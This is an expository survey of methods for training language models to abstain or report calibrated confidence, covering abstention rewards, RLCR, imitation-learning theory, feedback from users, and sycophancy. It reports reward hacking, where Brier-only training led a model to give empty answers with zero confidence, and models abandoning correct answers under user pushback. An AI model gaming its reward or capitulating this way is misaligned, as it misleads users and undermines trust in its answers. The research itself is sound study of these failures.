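Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it an incentive to guess. Researchers have tried to remove this incentive by scoring abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one, or by asking the model to state a probability with each answer and scoring that too.

### A separate score for abstaining

Let a right answer score R, a wrong one W and an abstention A. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected score when pR + (1 − p)W > A, which rearranges to

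p > (A − W) / (R − W).

If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an admission of ignorance 0, the confidence threshold for answering is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for wrong and right answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, which gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varies the score r for abstaining, so its threshold is (1 + r)/2. Abstaining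 can be worthwhile even when r is negative. At r = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25, because an abstention loses half a point and a mistake loses a whole one.

### A score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

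z − (q − z)².

The first term is the ordinary correctness reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that stating q = p maximizes the expected reward, since any other value lowers it below p². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20.

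This reward gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, even though a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would also get a perfect Brier score. A model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right, while a deliberate mistake earns 0. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

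This protection disappears without the correctness term. A model that reports its true probability p of being right then gets an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is easy to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63% to zero because it had learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

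Suppose the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, replaces the Brier score. Even with the correctness term in place, a deliberate mistake then again earns more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. In a toy task, a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. It gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time when trained with the logarithmic score, while the Brier score led it to make real predictions, of which 34.4% were right. The logarithmic version didn't collapse into this behavior on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

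The two designs are closely related, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Take the threshold rule from the first section, under which an answer scores z − τ and an abstention 0. A model that states confidence q would answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it. Its average score over all thresholds is

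∫₀^q (z − τ) dτ = qz − q²/2,

which is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. Training on stated confidence therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct approach of telling the model a randomly chosen threshold for each question and training it with the three-outcome reward. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, barely changed its behavior when the threshold changed, and it abstained too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Training on stated confidence worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, it gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training on correctness alone, and slightly higher accuracy.

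### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, so earlier reinforcement learning doesn't complicate the comparison as it did in the studies of Qwen3. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

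| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, AUROC | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model trained to spot errors | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

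RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than a second full-sized model trained only to predict errors, especially on the unfamiliar tests.

The correctness reward left the model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the other tests it made calibration worse than before training. This is clearer evidence of damage than in most of the studies in the previous section. But the correctness-trained model had not been trained to state a confidence, and the researchers obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of its answer. To check whether this explained the poor calibration, they also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty first, as the RLCR model does. This lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of its improvement came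 from the reward.

Results varied widely between the tests behind these averages. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.06 after RLCR and 0.38 after training on correctness. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR did worse (0.30 against 0.09) because it left the model underconfident on a test where both models got about 91% right. A model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated on a test this easy because most of its answers are correct.

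SimpleQA is the closest of these tests to the question about Kalai's birthday. Both models got about 12% of it right, and RLCR cut ECE from 0.88 to 0.34, but RLCR's AUROC was only 0.60. One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, which was Annick Bricaud. The correctness-trained model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered Dr. David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence and added that he was not well known in the field. RLCR had trained the model to report low confidence in its guess but not to withhold it, so a developer would have to add a confidence cutoff to make the model abstain.

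Training on maths gave similar results. ECE on maths problems was 0.10 after RLCR and 0.26 after training on correctness, with nearly equal accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tried starting with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. This raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

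Wu and colleagues' model, also trained only on maths, partly transferred to SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge. The AUROC supports this, but the remaining calibration error is very large, since the model got only 6% of the questions right and could have had almost no error by stating 6% confidence every time.

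They also extended the method to long answers, in which the model states a confidence for each step but the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Multiplying the steps' confidences can hide overconfidence in individual steps, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, a sensible confidence for a solution that is probably wrong. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79 with the lowest value and 0.74 with the product.

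### Why the right incentive may teach nothing

A reward can favor abstaining in theory and still have no effect on training. Suppose a model answers the Haydn question eight times and gets it right twice, and we calculate advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. Under a correctness reward, the group's mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Under the threshold rule at τ = 0.75, a right answer scores 0.25, a wrong one scores −0.75, and the mean is −0.5, so the advantages are again +0.75 and −0.25.

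The penalty cancels out because, as Terven and colleagues point out, raising τ lowers every answer's reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. In schemes that widen the gap between right and wrong answers, such as +1 and −λ, the advantages grow, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them back.

Now replace one of the wrong answers with "I don't know":

| Reward | Each right answer (2) | Each wrong answer (5) | "I don't know" (1) |
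|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Threshold rule, τ = 0.75 | +0.66 | −0.34 | +0.41 |

The threshold rule now encourages abstaining, while the correctness reward discourages it. Under the threshold rule, right answers still have the largest advantage, but the average advantage of the seven answers is −0.06. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can only become more or less willing to answer, and abstaining is the better choice.

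The model learns when to abstain only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Training can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains. If it always abstains, every sample gets the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model can't learn to answer again. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised examples of "I don't know", as Goldberg proposed.

### Varying the reward for "I don't know"

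Jha and colleagues ran into both problems. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams with four options, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth. These are the results without a supervised start, as rounded percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined:

| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
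|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained in the top row, which makes sense because even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. In the bottom row, Granite collapsed into abstaining on every question.

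Granite's collapse made it useless but hardly lowered its reward. Before this training, it got 47% of the questions right, so answering every question would have earned about −0.06 per question, while abstaining on every question earned 0.30. The more selective behavior in the row above would have earned 0.32 under the same reward. Qwen could answer more questions correctly and had more to gain from being selective, and it earned about 0.50. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

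On maths problems without answer options, by contrast, Granite rarely abstained. Before training, it did so only 0.03% of the time when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, with eight samples per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right and never abstained. Jha and colleagues blame insufficient exploration. The low abstention rate before training supports this explanation, though the low threshold of 0.375 also weakened the incentive to abstain.

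They then tried two kinds of supervised start. One replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions that the model had got wrong. On the maths problems, with r = −0.5, both taught Granite to abstain:

| Supervised start | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
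| R-Tuning labels | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that random labels work better and suggest that starting with R-Tuning failed because it left the model abstaining about 60% of the time. But both models scored poorly on the reward used to train them. At r = −0.5 they averaged about −0.11 and −0.35 per problem, while the model that never abstained would have averaged 0.32.

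Random labels look worse on the medical questions. With r = −0.25, the model that started from random labels was right on 49% of the questions it answered, barely above the original model's 47% on all the questions. It was declining questions almost at random, much like the model in Kang and colleagues' random control.

The threshold formula also predicted behavior poorly. With R-Tuning as the starting point, abstention on maths rose from 5% at r = −0.95 to 81% at r = −0.25, but on the medical questions it stayed between 4% and 8% as r went from −0.5 to 0.1. A developer would have to find a suitable reward by trial and error for each model and dataset.

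### Rewarding a model for knowing its own consistency

An and Xu's consistency reward avoids part of the exploration problem, because the model attempts an answer even when it then writes "unsure", and training can use that attempt. The reward favors "sure" if at least five of the ten sampled answers mean the same as the attempted answer, and "unsure" otherwise.

Suppose the model gives 1791 as the year of Haydn's death six times, 1809 three times and 1805 once. The right year is 1809, but the reward favors "sure" after 1791 and "unsure" after 1809. The additional reward for correctness applies to 1809 whether the model adds "sure" or "unsure", so it pushes the model toward the right year but doesn't penalize it for being sure of a wrong one.

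The method nevertheless transferred well. Llama 3 8B, again trained on ParaRel, had a reliability score of 74.3 on that dataset, a little below R-Tuning's. But on TriviaQA it scored 70.8, far above R-Tuning's 49.5, and still answered 61.7% of all questions correctly. The same reinforcement learning with one uncertainty score per question, instead of one per answer, reached 65.0. This suggests that judging answers individually helps.

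Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) take a more elaborate approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They mainly target faithfulness, meaning that the confidence a model states for each sentence should match how consistently it makes the same claim across samples. A model that makes the same mistake in every sample is faithful if it states that mistake with full confidence. Smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy and ordinary calibration.

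The metacognitive part asks the model to predict how faithful its own confidence scores are. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the measured consistency, and F̂ the model's prediction of that share. Training computes

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

and, for responses with above-average faithfulness, multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. A prediction that is off by 0.3 still gives 1.91, so moderate errors make little difference.

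Liu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the output format, then trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set about less well-known facts. Across ten datasets, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.54 before training, 0.51 after training without the multiplier and 0.83 after training with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84. With the multiplier, Llama was more faithful to its own consistency, but that consistency matched the truth less well, and its Brier score was worse (0.26, compared with 0.20 without the multiplier).

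### Confidence that bunches at a few values

Stated confidence also has an exploration problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three open models on maths problems before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers usually came with one of a few high values.

RLCR then has few low values to reward. The paper proves that the push toward a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

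push toward value i = πᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ its expected reward and ū the average expected reward. Imagine a model that has a 30% chance of being right but states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The push toward 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if it stated the two values equally often.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still gave mostly high confidence scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may also explain why Damani and colleagues found that RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less than Qwen2.5-7B. After training, Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, while Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores covered the whole range.

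The proposed remedy is again to start with supervised training, here called CalibSFT. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets the *Middlemarch* question right 70% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.85 and its wrong ones 0.35, so the average target across all responses is 0.70. The training data contains equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, and the model doesn't learn to copy the reasoning in wrong responses.

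With this supervised start, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Average calibration and discrimination also improved for the other four reward designs tested. The supervised stage alone reduced AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so reinforcement learning was still needed to teach the model which of its answers to doubt.

Another option is to reward diversity directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements the correctness and Brier rewards with rewards for diversity and for coverage at set levels of risk. With these added, removing the Brier reward made little difference or helped, so it may not be essential.

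### When the grader is wrong

All of these rewards except the consistency scores depend on a check of whether the answer is right, and that check is sometimes wrong. A reviewer examined 150 responses from Terven and colleagues' experiments and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so 40 out of 150 isn't an overall error rate.

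Such mistakes matter more when wrong answers carry a penalty. If the grader rejects a share f of right answers, an answer with probability p of being right earns credit with probability p(1 − f). With p = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the model gets credit only 64% of the time, so at τ = 0.75 it learns to abstain on a question it should answer. Under a plain correctness reward, the same grader would lower the model's score but give it no reason to abstain.

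Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because grading errors could make training unstable. Their HotpotQA training used exact matching, which is harsher. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant paragraphs removed. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would mark this wrong and reward lower confidence.

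## Correcting a model's own answers in interaction

Exact matching could only mark the answer "French" as wrong, whereas a teacher could have said that Jacques Sernas was French but born in Lithuania.

A correction in words can carry much more information than a score. If a model guesses 15 June for Kalai's birthday, a score of 0 rules out one day of the year, while "it's in autumn" rules out about three quarters of the year. But neither reply indicates that the model should have abstained. Telling the model that it had no basis for naming a date gives it no information about the birthday, but might help when it is asked about another obscure person. So a correction can teach a model a fact or when to abstain, and teaching one well is weak evidence of teaching the other.

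### Why a guess can look like evidence

The formal case for interaction starts from a mistake an imitator can make after guessing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but they leave out what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Every choice in training came from someone who knew, so the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

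Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about the hidden fact. The model should learn only from what happens afterwards.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the learner gets feedback and can try again. It uses a version of the bandit problem in which one of five levers is correct for a whole episode. Suppose the expert knows which lever is correct and pulls it 90% of the time, otherwise choosing one of the other four at random. After each pull, a "right" or "wrong" message appears, which is false 30% of the time.

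The learner pulls lever 3 at random and gets the message "wrong". An imitator that treats the pull as the expert's weighs each possibility by how likely the expert would have been to pull lever 3 and how likely the message would then have been:

- If lever 3 is correct, the weight is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- If another lever is correct, the weight is 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175, or 0.07 for all four together.

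The imitator's probability that lever 3 is correct is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. A learner that treats the pull as its own random choice leaves out the expert's probabilities and gets 0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.3/3.1, or about 10%. Both learners began at 20%, so a message saying "wrong" has made the imitator far more confident in its guess. It will probably pull the same lever again, which makes matters worse:

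| Times the learner has pulled lever 3 and got "wrong" | Imitator's probability that lever 3 is correct | Probability if the learner treats the pulls as its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 79% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% |

Each pull multiplies the odds of lever 3 against any other lever by 36, while each "wrong" divides them by only 7/3. The feedback would have to be right more than 97% of the time for one "wrong" to outweigh one pull. If the expert were worse and erred half the time, a pull would multiply the odds by only 4, and the threshold would fall to 80%.

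In simulations of 2,000 steps, Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries of this kind. A small change in either error rate could switch the imitator from matching the expert to repeating its first lever forever, a strategy that succeeds a fifth of the time. The learner that treated its actions as its own matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. They saw a related problem in simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew, where giving an ordinary imitator the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average.

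*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. A model asked who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author. Similarly, a model that has guessed "15 June" as Kalai's birthday could go on to give his star sign based on that date.

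It isn't clear how much real hallucination this explains. The experiments in these papers used bandits, simulated robots and simple games. Text on the web also contains many mistakes and corrections, so the people who write it are probably more like the expert who errs half the time. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the context reveals most of what the expert knew.

The argument also doesn't favor corrections over scores. Swamy and colleagues' guarantees cover both methods that ask an expert about the learner's actions and methods that learn by acting in the environment, with no expert to ask. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion, again without an expert. These results support on-policy training, which already includes RLHF and RLVR.

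### Labelling the situations a learner reaches

The classic way to combine an expert with on-policy training is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In its simplest form, the trainer:

1. trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations
2. lets the learner act and records the situations it gets into
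3. asks the expert what to do in each of those situations
4. adds the expert's answers to all the earlier data and trains again
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that does best on a separate test.

One of their tests was steering a car in a racing game. An expert driver rarely drifts to the edge of the track, so demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back, which a learner needs when it drifts there.

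Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If an ordinary imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. For DAgger, the theorem states that at least one of the trained versions π satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

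J is the expected total cost, and π* is the expert. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. ε_N is the average loss of the policy that, in hindsight, best fits all the situations collected. O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound for ordinary imitation is 100 extra mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. DAgger's bound is one extra mistake plus the constant when u = 1 and ε_N = 0.01.

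The theorem requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, with unlimited samples in each round. The training loss must be bounded, strongly convex and at least as large as the error rate. If the expert shares control while the trainer collects data, the expert's share must shrink quickly. Neural networks generally violate the convexity condition, so the theorem is only a guide for language models. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than ordinary imitation's.

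### Why this helps little with a one-off question

The birthday question has one step, so T = 1 and both bounds allow an extra loss of about the error rate. The learner gets no later observation that would let it recover. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee does not apply either, because it concerns average performance over a long episode in which the history eventually reveals the hidden fact.

DAgger itself reduces to plain imitation here, because the only situation the learner reaches is the question, and an expert who knows the date will label it with the date. Repeating the process doesn't help, since the learner still has no way to work out the date.

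To teach abstention, the expert would have to answer "I don't know" whenever the model doesn't know, even if the expert does. R-Tuning already produces such labels without an expert, by grading the model's answers. Whether the label reflects the model's knowledge therefore matters most, and asking an expert about situations the model itself encounters doesn't ensure that it does.

The theory applies better to long answers and conversations. An invented birthday early in a biography can lead to an invented age at graduation, and a model trained on its own drafts could learn to retract the birthday. In a conversation, the user's reply can provide the later observation that a one-off question lacks. Correcting the model on one question might also change how it answers others, but none of these theorems covers such generalization.

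### Learning from users' replies

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn ordinary replies into a training signal. They put the user's next message into the prompt and check how it changes the probability of each token in the original response:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)].

Here x is the conversation so far, yᵢ the i-th token of the response, y₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it, and o the user's next message. Training makes yᵢ more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. From such a complaint, the method can learn which part of the response to keep, which it can't learn from a single score for the whole response.

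The model thus acts as its own teacher, with the user's reply as extra information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a similar idea. The model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and is then trained to make its first attempt more like the revised one.

This brings back the problem of the better-informed demonstrator when the goal is to teach a model to admit ignorance. If the user's reply contains the right birthday, the teacher can write it, but the student won't have that reply when it answers the next user. Whether the student learns to guess then depends on how it is trained to match the teacher. Suppose that once it has the date, the teacher gives a probability of about 99% to the right day, 1% to "I don't know" and one in a million to each wrong day. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers would train an uninformed student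 to match the average of those answers over many people, so it would say "I don't know" about 1% of the time and guess a date the rest of the time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead minimize the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the student for writing anything the teacher considers very unlikely. An uninformed student then does best by following the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, which in this invented case means saying "I don't know" about 96% of the time. This happens because the teacher gives "I don't know" a 1% chance for everyone but considers any particular date almost impossible for nearly everyone. If the teacher gave "I don't know" only one chance in a million, the student would go back to guessing dates.

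Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations, selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. With unselected conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains were smaller. The study didn't test whether the training taught models to admit ignorance, and none of its five main measures covered calibration or abstention.

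Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the responses in the same conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This is a weak comparison between correction and imitation, because the fine-tuning trained the model to imitate responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including many that users had complained about, and made no use of the complaints.

Those logged responses also limit the main experiment, since the users were correcting other models. Ortega and colleagues explain that old records can't fully replace live interaction because a recorded reply no longer fits once the learner departs from the record. For example, a user's objection to GPT-4's answer of "3 July" isn't a response to Qwen's answer of "15 June".

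Live user feedback is less useful for obscure facts, because people who ask for them usually can't tell whether the answer is wrong. They notice code that doesn't run or an instruction the model ignored, but they may accept an invented birthday and change the subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated user replies usually had almost no effect on training. When they did have an effect, they sometimes slightly reinforced the original response, especially tokens the model had been unsure about, which may well be the guesses that training should discourage.

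### An explanation or just another try?

An improvement after feedback may come simply from having another attempt. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the two effects using thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each of which served as both student and teacher. A student had up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, it got feedback from a teacher model, feedback it had written itself, or no feedback. These are the average percentages of problems solved within ten attempts:

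| Task | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

This comes close to comparing explanations with bare scores, because asking a student to try again after a wrong answer implies that the answer was wrong. Explanations from a good teacher added 9 to 17 percentage points. The benefit of any given teacher is probably smaller, since the last column shows results for whichever teacher worked best for each student. Most of the gain came early, and the second attempt alone accounted for 31% to 58% of the total.

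Average improvement varied much more between students than between teachers, so a good explanation is of limited use to a student model that can't act on it.

The experiment tested how models use feedback within a conversation but didn't train them on it. It also gave no credit for abstaining. A model with ten attempts at Kalai's birthday would have about a 3% chance of guessing it, or 11% if told it is in autumn. By this measure, the hint would count as a success even though the model was still guessing.

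### Confidence after a user objects

Feedback can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then sent a message meant to persuade them to change their answers. They measured confidence before and after the message using length-adjusted token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error rose from 6.4 to 26.4 percentage points on TriviaQA, from 7.3 to 21.6 on SciQ and from 24.1 to 35.0 on Natural Questions. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose by only about four to six points, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

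The Llama model became more overconfident after the message. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer changed from right to wrong. Its stated confidence also became less reliable, with expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rising from 22.0 to 41.7. Part of the change in token probabilities may be the effect that Kim and Kang measured, in which text earlier in the context raises an answer's probability whether or not the answer is right. A user who names a wrong answer adds it to that context.

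This is a risk for methods that learn from users' replies. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the teacher is the model after it has read the user's message, which is when Zhang, Li and colleagues found confidence least trustworthy. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies stated confidence in this kind of self-distillation, where the teacher has feedback or a solution that the student lacks. Its subtitle refers to a "decoupling" of capability and calibration.

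However, the model's internal activations still contain the information needed for good calibration. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from these activations, using graded answers from both turns. It reduced Llama's ECE after the persuasive message to between 2.3 and 6.4 points on the three datasets. This didn't change the language model, so a developer would still have to use the estimate to decide when to withhold an answer.

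### Giving up right answers

Models often abandon right answers when a user objects. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested a Llama and a Qwen model, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on TriviaQA using several styles of pushback. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, while the same pushback corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. Llama dropped its answer without giving another in 8.2% of cases, six times as often as Qwen. This looks more like abstention, but the model is still giving up a right answer.

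*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller effects. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its answer after false counter-claims in 18% of trials.

Whether pushback does more harm than good depends on how many answers were right to begin with, as Lee (2026) shows in *Room to Reconsider*. Let a be the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

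(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when a is below c/(c + k). Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply, up to a length limit, before giving a final answer.

| Model, test and reply limit | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
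|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 points |

Only the gain of 5.7 points is clearly distinguishable from zero. When Qwen3-4B had more room to reason, it corrected far more of its mistakes, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose much less. A test that cuts replies short therefore mainly understates a model's ability to correct itself, and can make pushback look useless or harmful when it would help.

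By the same formula, the break-even accuracy for Aamir's models was only about 24%, so pushback would help only if they were wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers to short factual questions, and that neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement with Lee. A model can compare four options again and notice a mistake, but it can't do the same for a fact it never learned. In that case the best response to "Are you sure?" is to abstain, which Lee's models couldn't do because they had to choose a letter.

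Training a model to stand firm could also make it correct fewer of its mistakes. In a test that gave Qwen3-4B no chance to reason, Lee altered the model's activations to make it keep its answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### Which stage of training teaches models to give in?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared thirteen versions of open models, from pretraining to release. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version trained beyond pretraining gave them up more often than the pretrained model it came from, even at the same level of initial certainty. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers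 they were least certain of and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of.

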